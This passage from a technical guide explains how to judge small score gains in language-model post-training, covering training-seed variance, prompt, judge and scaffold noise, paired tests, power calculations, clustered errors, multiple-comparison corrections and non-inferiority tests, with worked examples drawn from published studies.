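Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, found far less variation. Their method, CANON, trains a model without an answer key. The model generates 32 solutions to each problem, and a frozen copy of it is given one that reaches the most common answer. Given that solution, the copy computes the probability of each possible next token at every point in the 32 solutions, and training moves the model towards those probabilities.

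Three CANON training runs of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 76.4, 75.7 and 75.8 on 83 problems from AMC 2023, an American mathematics contest. The reported standard deviation is 0.3 points, but the formula used for the Greek study's 4.4 gives 0.4. Testing a fixed checkpoint three times on the same problems gave standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.8, so retraining added little or no variation beyond generation noise. A 9-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.7 across training runs. The smaller model's was 1.7 on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

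Even with this steady recipe, the choice of test problems adds considerable noise. CANON raised the AIME 2024 score by 12.1 points when the model trained on those problems without their answers. Repeated evaluations of the checkpoints had standard deviations of about 1 point, but when Gkountouras and colleagues resampled the 30 problems, the 95% interval for the gain ran from 5.3 to 19.8 points.

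Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026) report the opposite case in *Projected Distillation*. They trained models on problems that the models had failed in all 16 attempts. A stronger model edited each failed attempt as little as possible to make it correct, and the student learned to prefer the corrected version. Three checkpoints trained this way on mathematics, differing only in their training seed, scored 74.9, 31.1 and 68.8 on MATH500. Re-evaluating a single checkpoint on a large benchmark typically moved its score by about 0.6 points. Deshmukh and colleagues put the variation between seeds at roughly fifty times the variation from re-evaluation.

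The same paper includes an RL method for comparison. On a tool-use benchmark, its three runs averaged 14.0% on held-out problems, with a standard error of 14.0 points. Since scores can't be negative, the mean and standard error of three runs can be equal here only if two of the scores are zero. So two runs produced models that solved none of the held-out problems, and the third scored about 42%, down from about 84% for the untrained model.

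The amount of training may explain part of the difference between these studies. CANON updated the model's parameters only about a dozen times on the AMC problems, and its teacher was a copy of the model itself, so the runs had little opportunity to diverge. The Greek recipe made about 1,850 updates (one pass through some 59,000 examples in batches of 32) and taught the model to reason in another language. Deshmukh and colleagues trained for 250 steps on problems chosen because the model could not solve them.

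The measurements also differ. Gkountouras and colleagues average 32 answers per problem, while the Greek study takes one greedy answer, which can flip when two tokens are almost equally probable. But such flips would mostly cancel over 1,000 items, so they are unlikely to explain a fall of more than 7 points. The three models in the Greek study were also mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. The study leaves open whether this design makes results more sensitive to the seed.

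The difference between the two studies could also be luck. If a recipe failed in one run out of three, a team that trained it three times would still see no failure 30% of the time. The method that gave a range of 2.3 to 27.7 points for the true standard deviation in the Greek study gives an upper limit of 2.4 for CANON's three AMC runs, so the two ranges just overlap. A small spread over three runs suggests that typical variation is small, but it can't rule out rare failures.

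Training-seed noise also depends on the benchmark. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed and counted how many pairs showed a statistically significant difference. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, more pairs did than chance alone would produce, so the seeds had created real differences between the models. Fewer pairs did on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage. A developer therefore cannot measure seed noise on one benchmark and apply it to the whole suite.

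### Prompts, judges and software

Other variation comes from choices that the tester makes once and then keeps, such as the wording of the prompt or the model that judges the answers. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows why a larger benchmark does not help with these. In simplified form, the variance of a score is:

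item variance / number of items + prompt variance / number of prompts + judge variance / number of judges

Adding items reduces only the error that comes from the items. Suppose item results have a standard deviation of 40 points, the choice of prompt moves the score with a standard deviation of 1 point, and there is no judge. With 400 items and one prompt, the standard error is 2.2 points, mostly from the items. Increasing the number of items to 10,000 lowers it to 1.1 points, and most of what remains comes from the prompt. A tester who considers only the items would then report a 95% margin of ±0.8 points instead of about ±2.1.

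Messing tested this on 4,676 comparisons between chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses. Three judge models scored every comparison under five prompt wordings, and the average over all 15 combinations served as the true value. Intervals based on one judge and one wording were supposed to contain that value 95% of the time. They came reasonably close to that rate with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the value only 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed the intervals without moving them closer to it.

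The size of each source of variation depends on the task. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the score, and their disagreements over particular items for another 16.7%. Prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, which is scored with an answer key instead of judges, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the prompt, a difference about as large as many reported gains from training.

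Testing two checkpoints with the same prompt and judge removes error that affects both equally, but not error that affects them differently, as when one checkpoint scores higher with a particular wording. Messing estimated this second kind of error for Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which AI agents carry out 89 tasks on a computer's command line. The data covered 17 models and six scaffolds, the software that gives an agent its instructions and tools. Some models did better with one scaffold and others with another, and this variation had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's intervals, which account only for variation between reruns of the same tasks, separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and scaffold, the intervals separated none of them.

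Whether scaffold variation counts as noise depends on what the evaluation is meant to show. A company that will use its model in only one product can treat that product's scaffold as fixed, but anyone who wants to claim that the model itself has become a better programmer should test it in several scaffolds.

Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures and got average scores between 74% and 80%. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so these differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single setup varied by similar amounts. Switching scaffolds had a clearer effect on SWE-bench Verified, changing the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

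The company that hosts an open model can also affect its score. Epoch AI found hosts that returned empty or truncated answers, and one that did not receive the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. Rerunning the benchmark would repeat these faults instead of averaging them out. They are most misleading when a team compares its own measurement of a new checkpoint with a published score for the old one.

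Smaller technical settings also affect scores. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, scores for reasoning models shift with how many requests the software processes at once and how it divides the model between GPUs. Deshmukh and colleagues found that scores varied between repeated runs even with greedy decoding. The server groups incoming requests differently each time, which slightly changes the rounding in its arithmetic and can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

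### Choosing benchmarks by signal and noise

A noisy benchmark can still be useful if the models it compares differ by much more than the noise. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models trained with similar amounts of compute, divided by the group's mean score. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by their mean. For example, a group of models might score between 40 and 50, with a mean of 45. If one model's last few checkpoints also average 45, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the ratio is 20.

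Estimating chance variation from the checkpoints of a single run takes less compute than training a model repeatedly. To test this shortcut, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten that differed in their starting values and ten that differed in the order of the training data. The benchmarks whose scores varied most across these models also tended to vary most between late checkpoints. The correlation was strong, with an R² of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

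They then tested whether the ratio identifies benchmarks that lead to good decisions. Using 25 pretraining datasets, they checked how often a benchmark's ranking of small models predicted its ranking of larger models trained on the same data. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this well, but their ratio explained about 63% of the variation between benchmarks. Taken together, 16 of MMLU's subjects had a higher ratio than the full test and predicted the larger models' ranking 2.6 percentage points more often. Some of the discarded subjects were probably badly made, since half of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

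Ettinger and colleagues used the same ratio to design the suite for Olmo 3's base models, measuring noise over the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier 13-billion-parameter model and signal across ten models from other developers. They replaced 1,000-item samples with full benchmarks where they could. They dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models kept switching between favouring "yes" and favouring "no". They left CRUXEval out of the coding average because it was too noisy, but kept it as a separate score because no other benchmark covered the skill it measured.

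The signal-to-noise ratio has limits as a guide to post-training. Its noise term is measured across checkpoints of one model, which all answer the same items, so it leaves out item-sampling noise. Its signal term came from models trained on quite different data, and a benchmark that separates those models may not separate two versions of a post-trained model, which may differ by only a point or two. Ettinger and colleagues took CRUXEval, a noisy benchmark, out of their average but continued to report it, which at least keeps regressions in that skill visible.

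## Testing a gain of one or two points on one benchmark

Suppose a team trains a model further on mathematics, then tests the old and new checkpoints on the same 1,000 problems. Each checkpoint answers every problem once. The old checkpoint scores 70.0% and the new one 71.5%. The result changed on 95 problems, with 55 going from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong, for a net gain of 15. The team wants to know whether the new checkpoint is better at such problems or whether chance could explain the gain.

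*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies standard experimental statistics to this kind of question. The goal is to estimate a model's score on all the items that a benchmark's makers could have written, which nobody can measure directly.

### From one score to a paired difference

For n independent items marked right or wrong, a model that gets a share p of them right has this standard error:

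SE of one score = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The formula gives standard errors of 1.45 points for the old checkpoint and 1.43 for the new one. With one answer per item, it covers both the noise from sampling items and the noise from generating answers. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so the old checkpoint's interval runs from 67.2% to 72.8%.

If the two checkpoints had answered different problems from the same source, their errors would be independent, and the standard error of the gain would be:

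SE of an unpaired difference = √(SE_old² + SE_new²)

The standard error is 2.03 points, more than the gain itself. Dividing the gain by its standard error gives a z-score of 0.74. By convention, a gain is statistically significant at the 5% level if z is at least 1.96.

The unpaired formula allows for the possibility that one checkpoint got an easier set of problems. Here both answered the same ones, so the team can use a paired comparison. Each problem scores +1 if it is newly right, −1 if it is newly wrong and 0 if nothing changed, and the gain is the average of these numbers. If g is the share of items newly right and l the share newly wrong:

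SE of a paired difference = √((g + l − (g − l)²) / n)

With g = 0.055 and l = 0.040, the standard error is 0.97 points. The z-score rises to 1.5, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.4 to +3.4 points. The team hasn't established a gain or ruled out a useful one.

Wang shows that a much older method, the sign test, leads to nearly the same answer. If training had made no difference, each of the 95 changed problems would have been equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. Tossing a coin 95 times gives a split at least as uneven as 55 to 40 about 15% of the time. (This is not the probability that the new checkpoint is no better. It is how often chance alone would produce a change this large.)

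A paired test needs more than the two scores, because the standard error depends on how many problems changed between right and wrong. If 20 problems had become right and 5 wrong, the scores would still be 70.0% and 71.5%, but z would be 3.0. With 155 newly right and 140 newly wrong, z would be 0.9. A reader who has only the published scores can use a rule of thumb from Wang's measurements that, for many benchmarks, the paired standard error of two models is close to the standard error of one model's score. In the example, that would give 1.45 points, which is too large because these two checkpoints agree on more problems than a typical pair of models.

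### How many items a small gain needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real gain. With 1,000 problems, the measured gain must reach about 1.9 points to be significant. If the true gain is 1.5 points, the test's power is only about one third, and any measured gain that is significant overstates the true one.

For 80% power at the 5% level, the required number of items is:

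n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Here δ is the true gain as a fraction and V is the variance of the item differences, which is g + l − (g − l)² when each model answers once. In the example V is 0.0948, so detecting a true gain of 1.5 points takes about 3,300 problems. The table gives the number of problems needed for other gains, assuming the old checkpoint scores 70% and 9.5% of results change.

| True gain | Items, paired | Items for each model, unpaired |
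|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,400 | 32,600 |
| 1.5 points | 3,300 | 14,400 |
| 2 points | 1,900 | 8,100 |
| 3 points | 820 | 3,600 |
| 5 points | 290 | 1,200 |

HumanEval, GPQA-Diamond and SWE-bench Verified all have 500 items or fewer, so none of them can reliably detect a 2-point gain with one answer per item, unless far fewer results change. Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point gain takes 969. (The example contains an arithmetic slip. Its stated assumptions give about 730.)

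### Answering each item several times

A team often can't get more items, but it can have both models answer the existing ones repeatedly. As with a single score, this reduces only the generation part of the variance V, not the item-sampling part. With K answers per item from each model:

SE = √((item part + generation part / K) / n)

Suppose three quarters of the variance in the example comes from generation. Ten answers per problem would then reduce the standard error from 0.97 to 0.56 points. If the measured gain stayed at 1.5 points, z would be 2.7, but the gain might also shrink when measured more precisely.

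Reaching 80% power takes about 1,100 problems with ten answers per problem, instead of 3,300 with one answer per problem. But each model then generates about 11,000 answers instead of 3,300, so adding new problems, when they are available, is a better use of compute.

The calculation has to start by averaging each model's scores across its repeated answers to an item. Miller warns against treating ten answers to each of 1,000 problems as 10,000 independent results, which would make the standard error much too small. For multiple-choice tests without written reasoning, Miller suggests using the probability the model assigns to the correct option as its score. This removes generation noise without repeated runs.

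Pairing and averaging together can make much smaller gains detectable. For typical pairs of models on HumanEval, Wang estimates that a gain must be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per task. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also compared two training runs from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified. The paired z-score was 1.7 with one answer per bug and 3.5 after averaging results over five consecutive checkpoints of each run. Because the averaged result compares two stretches of training, it is weaker evidence about any single checkpoint.

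A higher average may also matter less than it seems. Wang imagines one model that solves every problem 10% of the time and another that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The second model has the higher average, 50% to 10%. But if a program can check the answers, as with formal proofs, the first model will eventually solve every problem with repeated attempts, while the second will still solve only half. The average is the right measure when users see only one answer.

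### Items that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that items are independent. Several questions about one passage are not, since a model that misunderstands the passage may miss them all. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such benchmarks. To calculate one, subtract the average gain from each item's difference, add up the results within each group, and then:

clustered SE = √(sum of the squared group totals) / n

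If the items in a group tend to change together, the group totals are large and so is the standard error. If the changes are unrelated, they partly cancel within each group, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

If every group has m items, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the changes on two items in the same group. Suppose the 1,000 problems came in 200 groups of five, with ρ = 0.2. The variance would be 1.8 times as large and the standard error would be 1.3 points instead of 0.97, so z would fall from 1.5 to about 1.15.

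Miller measured how clustering affects the standard error of single scores for Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has many questions per passage, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in different languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On the reading test RACE-H, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51 points.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) uses GSM-Symbolic, which creates many variants of each word problem from a template, to show how much a score can vary when test problems share templates. For tests of 100 problems, the standard deviation of one model's score was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the model's score on the full collection only 51%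 of the time.

Clustering the data does not fully solve the problem when there are few groups. With ten templates, intervals based on resampling whole templates contained the full score 85% of the time. For tests of 40 SWE-bench Verified tasks from only two software projects, the equivalent figure was 53%. Qiu therefore estimates the correlation from earlier results that cover more groups, then widens the ordinary interval to match. For the ten-template tests, this raised the standard error from 3.4 to 9.4 points, close to the observed spread. In a paired comparison, the relevant correlation is between changes in results. It may be smaller because the effect of a template that is hard for both models largely cancels out.

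### Tests with 30 items

Adding 1.96 standard errors on either side of a score assumes that measured scores follow a bell curve around the true one. This normal approximation works well with thousands of items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using it with fewer than a few hundred. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, the mathematical result behind the approximation.)

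If a model solves 28 problems in a 30-problem contest, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 84% to 102%, even though accuracy cannot exceed 100%. If it solves all 30, the standard error is zero and the interval contains only 100%, as if the model could never fail. Less extreme scores are affected too. In simulations with 100 items, Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, a common alternative that resamples the items at random, also gave intervals that were too narrow.

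They recommend the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927 that always stays between 0% and 100%. It gives 79% to 98% for 28 correct answers out of 30, and 89% to 100% for 30 out of 30. A Bayesian interval, which starts from a range of possible accuracies and updates it with the results, performs about as well. Bayesian methods are also easier to extend to grouped items.

Comparisons between models have the same weakness. Suppose a new checkpoint solves four more contest problems than the old one and loses none. The paired formula gives z = 2.1, which looks significant. But if each changed problem were a coin toss, all four would land the same way 12.5% of the time. With one answer per problem and no losses, a gain must be at least six problems, or 20 points, to be significant at the 5% level in the exact sign test. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book on practical RL training, mentions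 an evaluation whose ranking changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500.

### A better checkpoint or a better recipe

A significant paired test supports the claim that one checkpoint is better than another on this kind of item. That is enough for a team choosing which of two finished models to release. A team that wants to reuse the data or recommend the training method in a paper needs evidence that the recipe will produce a better model when someone trains again. More test items couldn't provide this evidence, because they would only measure the same two training runs more precisely.

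To test a recipe, a team has to train several models with each version, or arm, using different seeds. For 80% power at the 5% level:

seeds per arm = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of scores between training runs of the same recipe, and Δ is the true gain. If σ is 1 point and Δ is 1.5 points, the formula gives about 7 seeds per arm, or 14 training runs. Because the team must also estimate σ from these few runs, it needs eight or nine seeds per arm. With only one run per arm, the worse recipe would score higher about one time in seven.

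The number of seeds needed grows with the square of the spread. With the 4.4-point spread that Kirouane and Petrocheilos found, detecting a 1.5-point gain would take about 135 seeds per arm. They calculated that detecting their own largest effects, 6.3 and 3.2 points, with 90% power would require about 11 and 40 seeds respectively, more than they could run in either case.

Three seeds can be enough to detect a large gain when results vary little between runs. *MLToolBench* (2026) compares two RL methods for training agents to do machine-learning development. On unfamiliar tasks, the three runs of the simpler method scored 44, 42 and 43%, and those of the new method scored 48, 47 and 49%. Each run was within 1 point of its method's mean, so the 5-point gain is clear, but a 1.5-point gain would not have been. All six runs started from the same SFT checkpoint, so the comparison doesn't measure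 variation from that earlier stage.

A single run can also hide a real improvement. An earlier draft of *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a paper on agents that operate websites, reported that one kind of training had failed in all 14 tests and concluded that it could not work. In a later replication with five seeds, the success rates were 81, 24, 86, 0 and 76%. The paper estimates that, with a spread of about 30 points between runs, a single-run comparison would show a true 7.7-point gain as a loss 33% to 44% of the time.

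More seeds do not remove item-sampling noise, because every run is tested on the same items. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a paper on RL with faulty rewards, states that its intervals describe variation between training seeds on a fixed set of 90 programming problems and leave out the uncertainty from choosing different problems. Showing that a training recipe improves programming in general requires both enough seeds and enough items.

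### Published gains, measured again

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested published gains in mathematics. Many of the models had been made by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small open reasoning model, with RL. They ran every test on the same kind of machine with the same software, chose the best answer-generation settings for each model, and averaged results over ten runs for the small contests and three for the larger benchmarks.

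The Open-RS models show the clearest contrast between claimed and retested scores. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, Dang and Ngo (2025) reported that Open-RS3 scored 46.7% on AIME'24 after only 50 training steps, above OpenAI's o1-preview. The table compares their claims with the retest, and the number after each ± sign is the standard deviation between evaluation runs. The claimed score for DeepScaleR, another model trained from the same starting model, is the one Dang and Ngo quote.

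| Model and benchmark | Claimed | Remeasured | Starting model, remeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3, AIME'24 | 46.7 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 28.7 ± 4.8 |
| DeepScaleR, AIME'24 | 43.1 | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 28.7 ± 4.8 |
| Open-RS2, AMC'23 | 80.0 | 73.0 ± 5.7 | 71.5 ± 3.9 |
| Open-RS2, MATH500 | 85.4 | 84.1 ± 0.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS3, MATH500 | 84.4 | 84.2 ± 1.1 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |

Open-RS3's lead over its starting model on AIME'24 shrank to one point, well within the noise. The claims for MATH500, which has 500 problems, held up much better than those for contests with 30 or 40. All the Open-RS scores that Dang and Ngo report for the two contests correspond to whole numbers of problems, such as 14 out of 30. Testing with one answer per problem would produce such scores, although Hochlehnert and colleagues list the models as tested with 32 answers per problem.

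Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that among the models trained this way, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks. This may be slightly too strict, because the ± figures give the spread of single runs, and an average of ten runs is about three times as precise. FastCuRL, another of the models, gained 7.6 points on AIME'24, more than generation noise alone can explain, and it matched or beat DeepScaleR on AMC'23, MATH500 and OlympiadBench. But it gained only 4.7 points on AIME'25, a newer contest, and each AIME contest has just 30 problems.

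Larger gains held up in the retest. One RL method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500, although Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. SFT on reasoning traces raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME'24 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME'25. The retest therefore doesn't show that post-training fails to improve reasoning. It covers small open models from early 2025 and mainly shows how little a high score on a tiny benchmark proves.

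Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025) later found other sources of false gains in *Evaluation is All You Need*. They too struggled to reproduce the improvements claimed for models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill. When they repeated an identical test with 64 answers per question, scores changed by at most 1.4 points. Using a different version of the AIME questions changed scores by up to 3.9 points, mainly because the versions handle diagrams differently. On GPQA-Diamond, reordering the options or moving the correct answer usually changed scores by more than 5 points. Some testing software always puts the correct answer first, so a new model tested that way could appear to beat an old one tested with shuffled options.

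Scoring the starting model too low can also create an apparent gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely shared RL papers with scores from official releases and standardized tests, including the retest by Hochlehnert's team, to which Prabhu also contributed. Most of the papers substantially under-reported the starting score. In several cases, the trained model scored below the correctly measured starting model. A paired test on the papers' own results would not have revealed this, because the starting model's answers came from a poor setup.

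A gain can also be unreliable if the training data contains the benchmark questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace unreliable RL results to this contamination. They recommend testing on uncontaminated benchmarks and, where possible, on several model families.

### What a report of a small gain should state

A reader needs the following to judge a gain of one or two points:

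- The number of items, how many became right and how many became wrong, and the gain with its paired standard error or interval. If the items come in groups, the report should give the number of groups and use a clustered standard error.
- The number of answers per item, the temperature, the prompt, the benchmark version and the software. The team should measure the old model itself in a setup that suits it, and compare the result with its published score.
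- How the team chose the checkpoint, and whether it used any of the test items to do so.
- The number of training runs for each version, with the score of every run.
- Whether the interval covers new answers, new items, new training runs or some combination of these.

Publishing the result for every item lets others repeat the paired test or apply a different one. For the 1,000-problem example, an accurate summary would be: "The new checkpoint scored 71.5% and the old one 70.0% on the same problems, answering each problem once. The new checkpoint solved 55 problems that the old one missed, and missed 40 that the old one solved, for a net gain of 1.5 points (95% interval −0.4 to +3.4). We trained the new version once, so we don't know whether the recipe would produce the same gain again."

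## Checking a whole suite for regressions

The team that gained 1.5 points on mathematics also has to check how the model's other scores changed. Suppose its suite has 20 benchmarks, and the change on each has a standard error of 1 point, close to the 0.97 points of the paired comparison. The team can test the change in the suite average or test each benchmark separately.

### The error of a suite average

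The change in the average is a weighted sum of the changes on the benchmarks. If those changes have standard errors s₁ to sₘ and their errors are independent, then:

SE of the average = √(w₁²s₁² + w₂²s₂² + … + wₘ²sₘ²)

With 20 equally weighted benchmarks and a standard error of 1 point on each, the standard error of the average change is √(20 × (1/20)²), or 0.22 points. If every benchmark really fell by 0.7 points, the measured average would typically be about 3 standard errors below zero, which is strong evidence of a loss. A single benchmark would typically be only 0.7 standard errors below zero. So a team can be confident that a model got worse even if it can't identify any specific skill that declined.

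One small benchmark can make a suite's average score much less precise. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2025) gives an example with tests of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Model B scores 7.5 points higher than model A on the smallest test and the same on the others, so its average is 2.5 points higher. The 95% interval for that lead runs from −1.0 to +5.9 points, and nearly all of its width comes from the 200-question test.

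The formula also fails when errors are shared. If every benchmark has the same standard error s, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then:

SE of the average = s × √(1/m + (1 − 1/m)ρ)

A correlation of 0.2 raises the error from 0.22 to 0.49 points, and adding benchmarks cannot bring it below 0.45. Longjohn and colleagues point out that assuming independence always understates the error when benchmark scores are positively correlated.

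A bad training seed is an extreme case, because it can lower many scores together. Suppose the seed moves all 20 benchmarks up or down by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 1 point, on top of their separate errors. The standard error of the average is then 1.02 points instead of 0.22, and only more training runs can reduce the seed's share of it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos came to regard repeated runs of an unchanged recipe as the control condition of their Greek study.

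This seed error matters for claims about a recipe, but not for choosing between two finished checkpoints. Even then, a faulty server setting that affects only one checkpoint can shift all of its scores.

### Twenty tests at once

To find a regression that doesn't show up in the average, the team also has to test each benchmark individually. Since it is looking only for drops in score, it can use one-sided tests, which lower the 5% threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 1.64.

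If training changed nothing, each test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. For 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Tests that share data tend to err together, which lowers this chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of four equally good models compared in pairs, which takes six tests. If the tests were independent, there would be at least one false alarm 26% of the time, but in a simulation with shared questions the rate was about 19%.

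The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 benchmarks, a fall on any one of them has to be significant at the 0.25% level, or 2.81 standard errors, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. But the team would then miss a true 3-point fall 42% of the time, compared with 9% without the correction. Getting back to 9% would take about twice as many items per benchmark.

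*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains that the Bonferroni correction limits the probability of any false positive, while the Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false positives among the results it flags. To apply Benjamini-Hochberg, the team sorts the benchmarks from lowest to highest p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a fall at least as large as the measured one. The limit for the benchmark at rank k is k × 5% / 20. The team finds the last benchmark whose p-value is within its limit, then flags it and every benchmark ranked before it.

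| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |

If the other 15 p-values are above 0.05, Bonferroni flags one regression here and Benjamini-Hochberg flags four. If no skill declined, every flag is false, so with independent tests Benjamini-Hochberg, like Bonferroni, flags any regressions at most 5% of the time. Benjamini-Hochberg is more useful than Bonferroni when several skills declined.

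The choice of correction can decide whether any result remains significant. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether assistants anticipate needs that the user did not mention, correlates one of its scores with six existing benchmarks across 16 models. Three of the six correlations were significant before correction. All three remained significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, but none did under Holm's method, a slightly more sensitive version of Bonferroni. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a paper on auditing models for bias, planted known effects in its data to see which method would find them. Benjamini-Hochberg found more of them than Bonferroni did, but a much larger share of the effects it flagged were false.

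In a regression check, a false alarm usually requires one more test on fresh items, while a missed regression reaches users. That favours using Benjamini-Hochberg to decide what to retest. Bonferroni is the better standard for a public claim that a particular skill got worse.

A third approach widens all the confidence intervals just enough that they simultaneously contain the true differences 95% of the time. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) uses such intervals separately for each way of prompting. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Llama-3.2-3B leads Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points when the prompt contains no solved examples and trails by 16.6 when it contains two. Averaging the two settings puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal, but the separate intervals show clear leads in opposite directions.

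### One verdict for the suite

Sometimes a team wants a single answer to whether anything got worse. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) proposes three tests for this, designed for methods that make a model cheaper to run. Each test starts from how many items on each benchmark went from right to wrong and how many went from wrong to right.

The pooled test adds up these counts over all benchmarks and applies a one-sided sign test to the totals. It has the most power when the damage is spread across the suite. The max-drop test finds the benchmark whose score dropped most relative to its noise, then simulates how large the biggest drop would be by chance. It works best when a single benchmark got worse. Fisher's method, which combines the p-values of all the benchmarks, is a compromise between the two. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the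 three tests gives a p-value below 0.05, so their overall false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, though it was lower in their simulations.

The three tests were tried on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with six benchmarks and 25,282 items. Rerunning the unmodified model, or moving it to different software or hardware, changed the result on 1.3% to 2.8% of items, and none of the tests flagged a regression. Storing the model's key-value cache in 8 bits lowered accuracy by 0.79 points. All three tests flagged that version, even though its score on one benchmark rose slightly.

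A version with its parameters stored in 8 bits is a closer example of a hidden regression. It lost only 0.11 points overall, and the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21. But the max-drop test and Fisher's method gave p-values of 0.014 and 0.013, as expected when one benchmark falls while the others keep the overall score steady. Chance could still explain the result, since this was one of six compressed versions tested, so it would be sensible to retest the benchmark that fell.

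### When "no significant regression" proves little

A report may find no significant regression only because it used too few items to detect one. Correcting for multiple tests makes regressions even harder to detect, because each test must meet a stricter threshold. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) states, about its own results, that finding nothing in a corrected test does not establish that the effect is practically zero.

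To show that little was lost, testers have to reverse the burden of proof. They first choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest regression they are willing to tolerate. As *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out the test, its starting assumption is that the new model is worse by more than the margin, and the data have to refute this. The testers calculate:

lower bound = observed change − 1.64 × SE

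They can claim non-inferiority only if the lower bound is above minus the margin.

Suppose the team's reading benchmark changes by −0.2 points with a standard error of 0.97, and the team had set a margin of 1 point. The drop is far from statistically significant. But the lower bound is −0.2 − 1.6, or about −1.8 points, so the model may have lost well over a point and the claim of non-inferiority fails. A sample of 1,000 items is too small to determine whether the loss exceeds the margin. With 4,000 items and the same observed change, the claim would just pass.

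If training truly cost nothing, a team that wants an 80% chance of passing needs this many items:

n = (1.64 + 0.84)² × V / margin²

V is again the variance of the item differences. If 9.5% of results change, as in the mathematics example, a margin of 1 point requires about 5,900 items and a margin of 2 points requires about 1,500.

Singh (2026) used 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals to calculate how many items a benchmark needs (*Certifying Compressed Language Models*). MMLU typically needs 2,164 items for a margin of 2 points and 8,656 for a margin of 1. GPQA, a much harder test, needs only 749 for the 2-point margin, because compression changed the result on 4.8% of its items, compared with 14.0% on MMLU. Singh says these sample sizes give 80% power to show equivalence, which requires ruling out both a loss and a gain larger than the margin. They give only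 about 60% power for that two-sided test, but they do give 80% for the one-sided test of a regression.

Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None had a margin declared in advance or came with the item results for the tasks it was based on.

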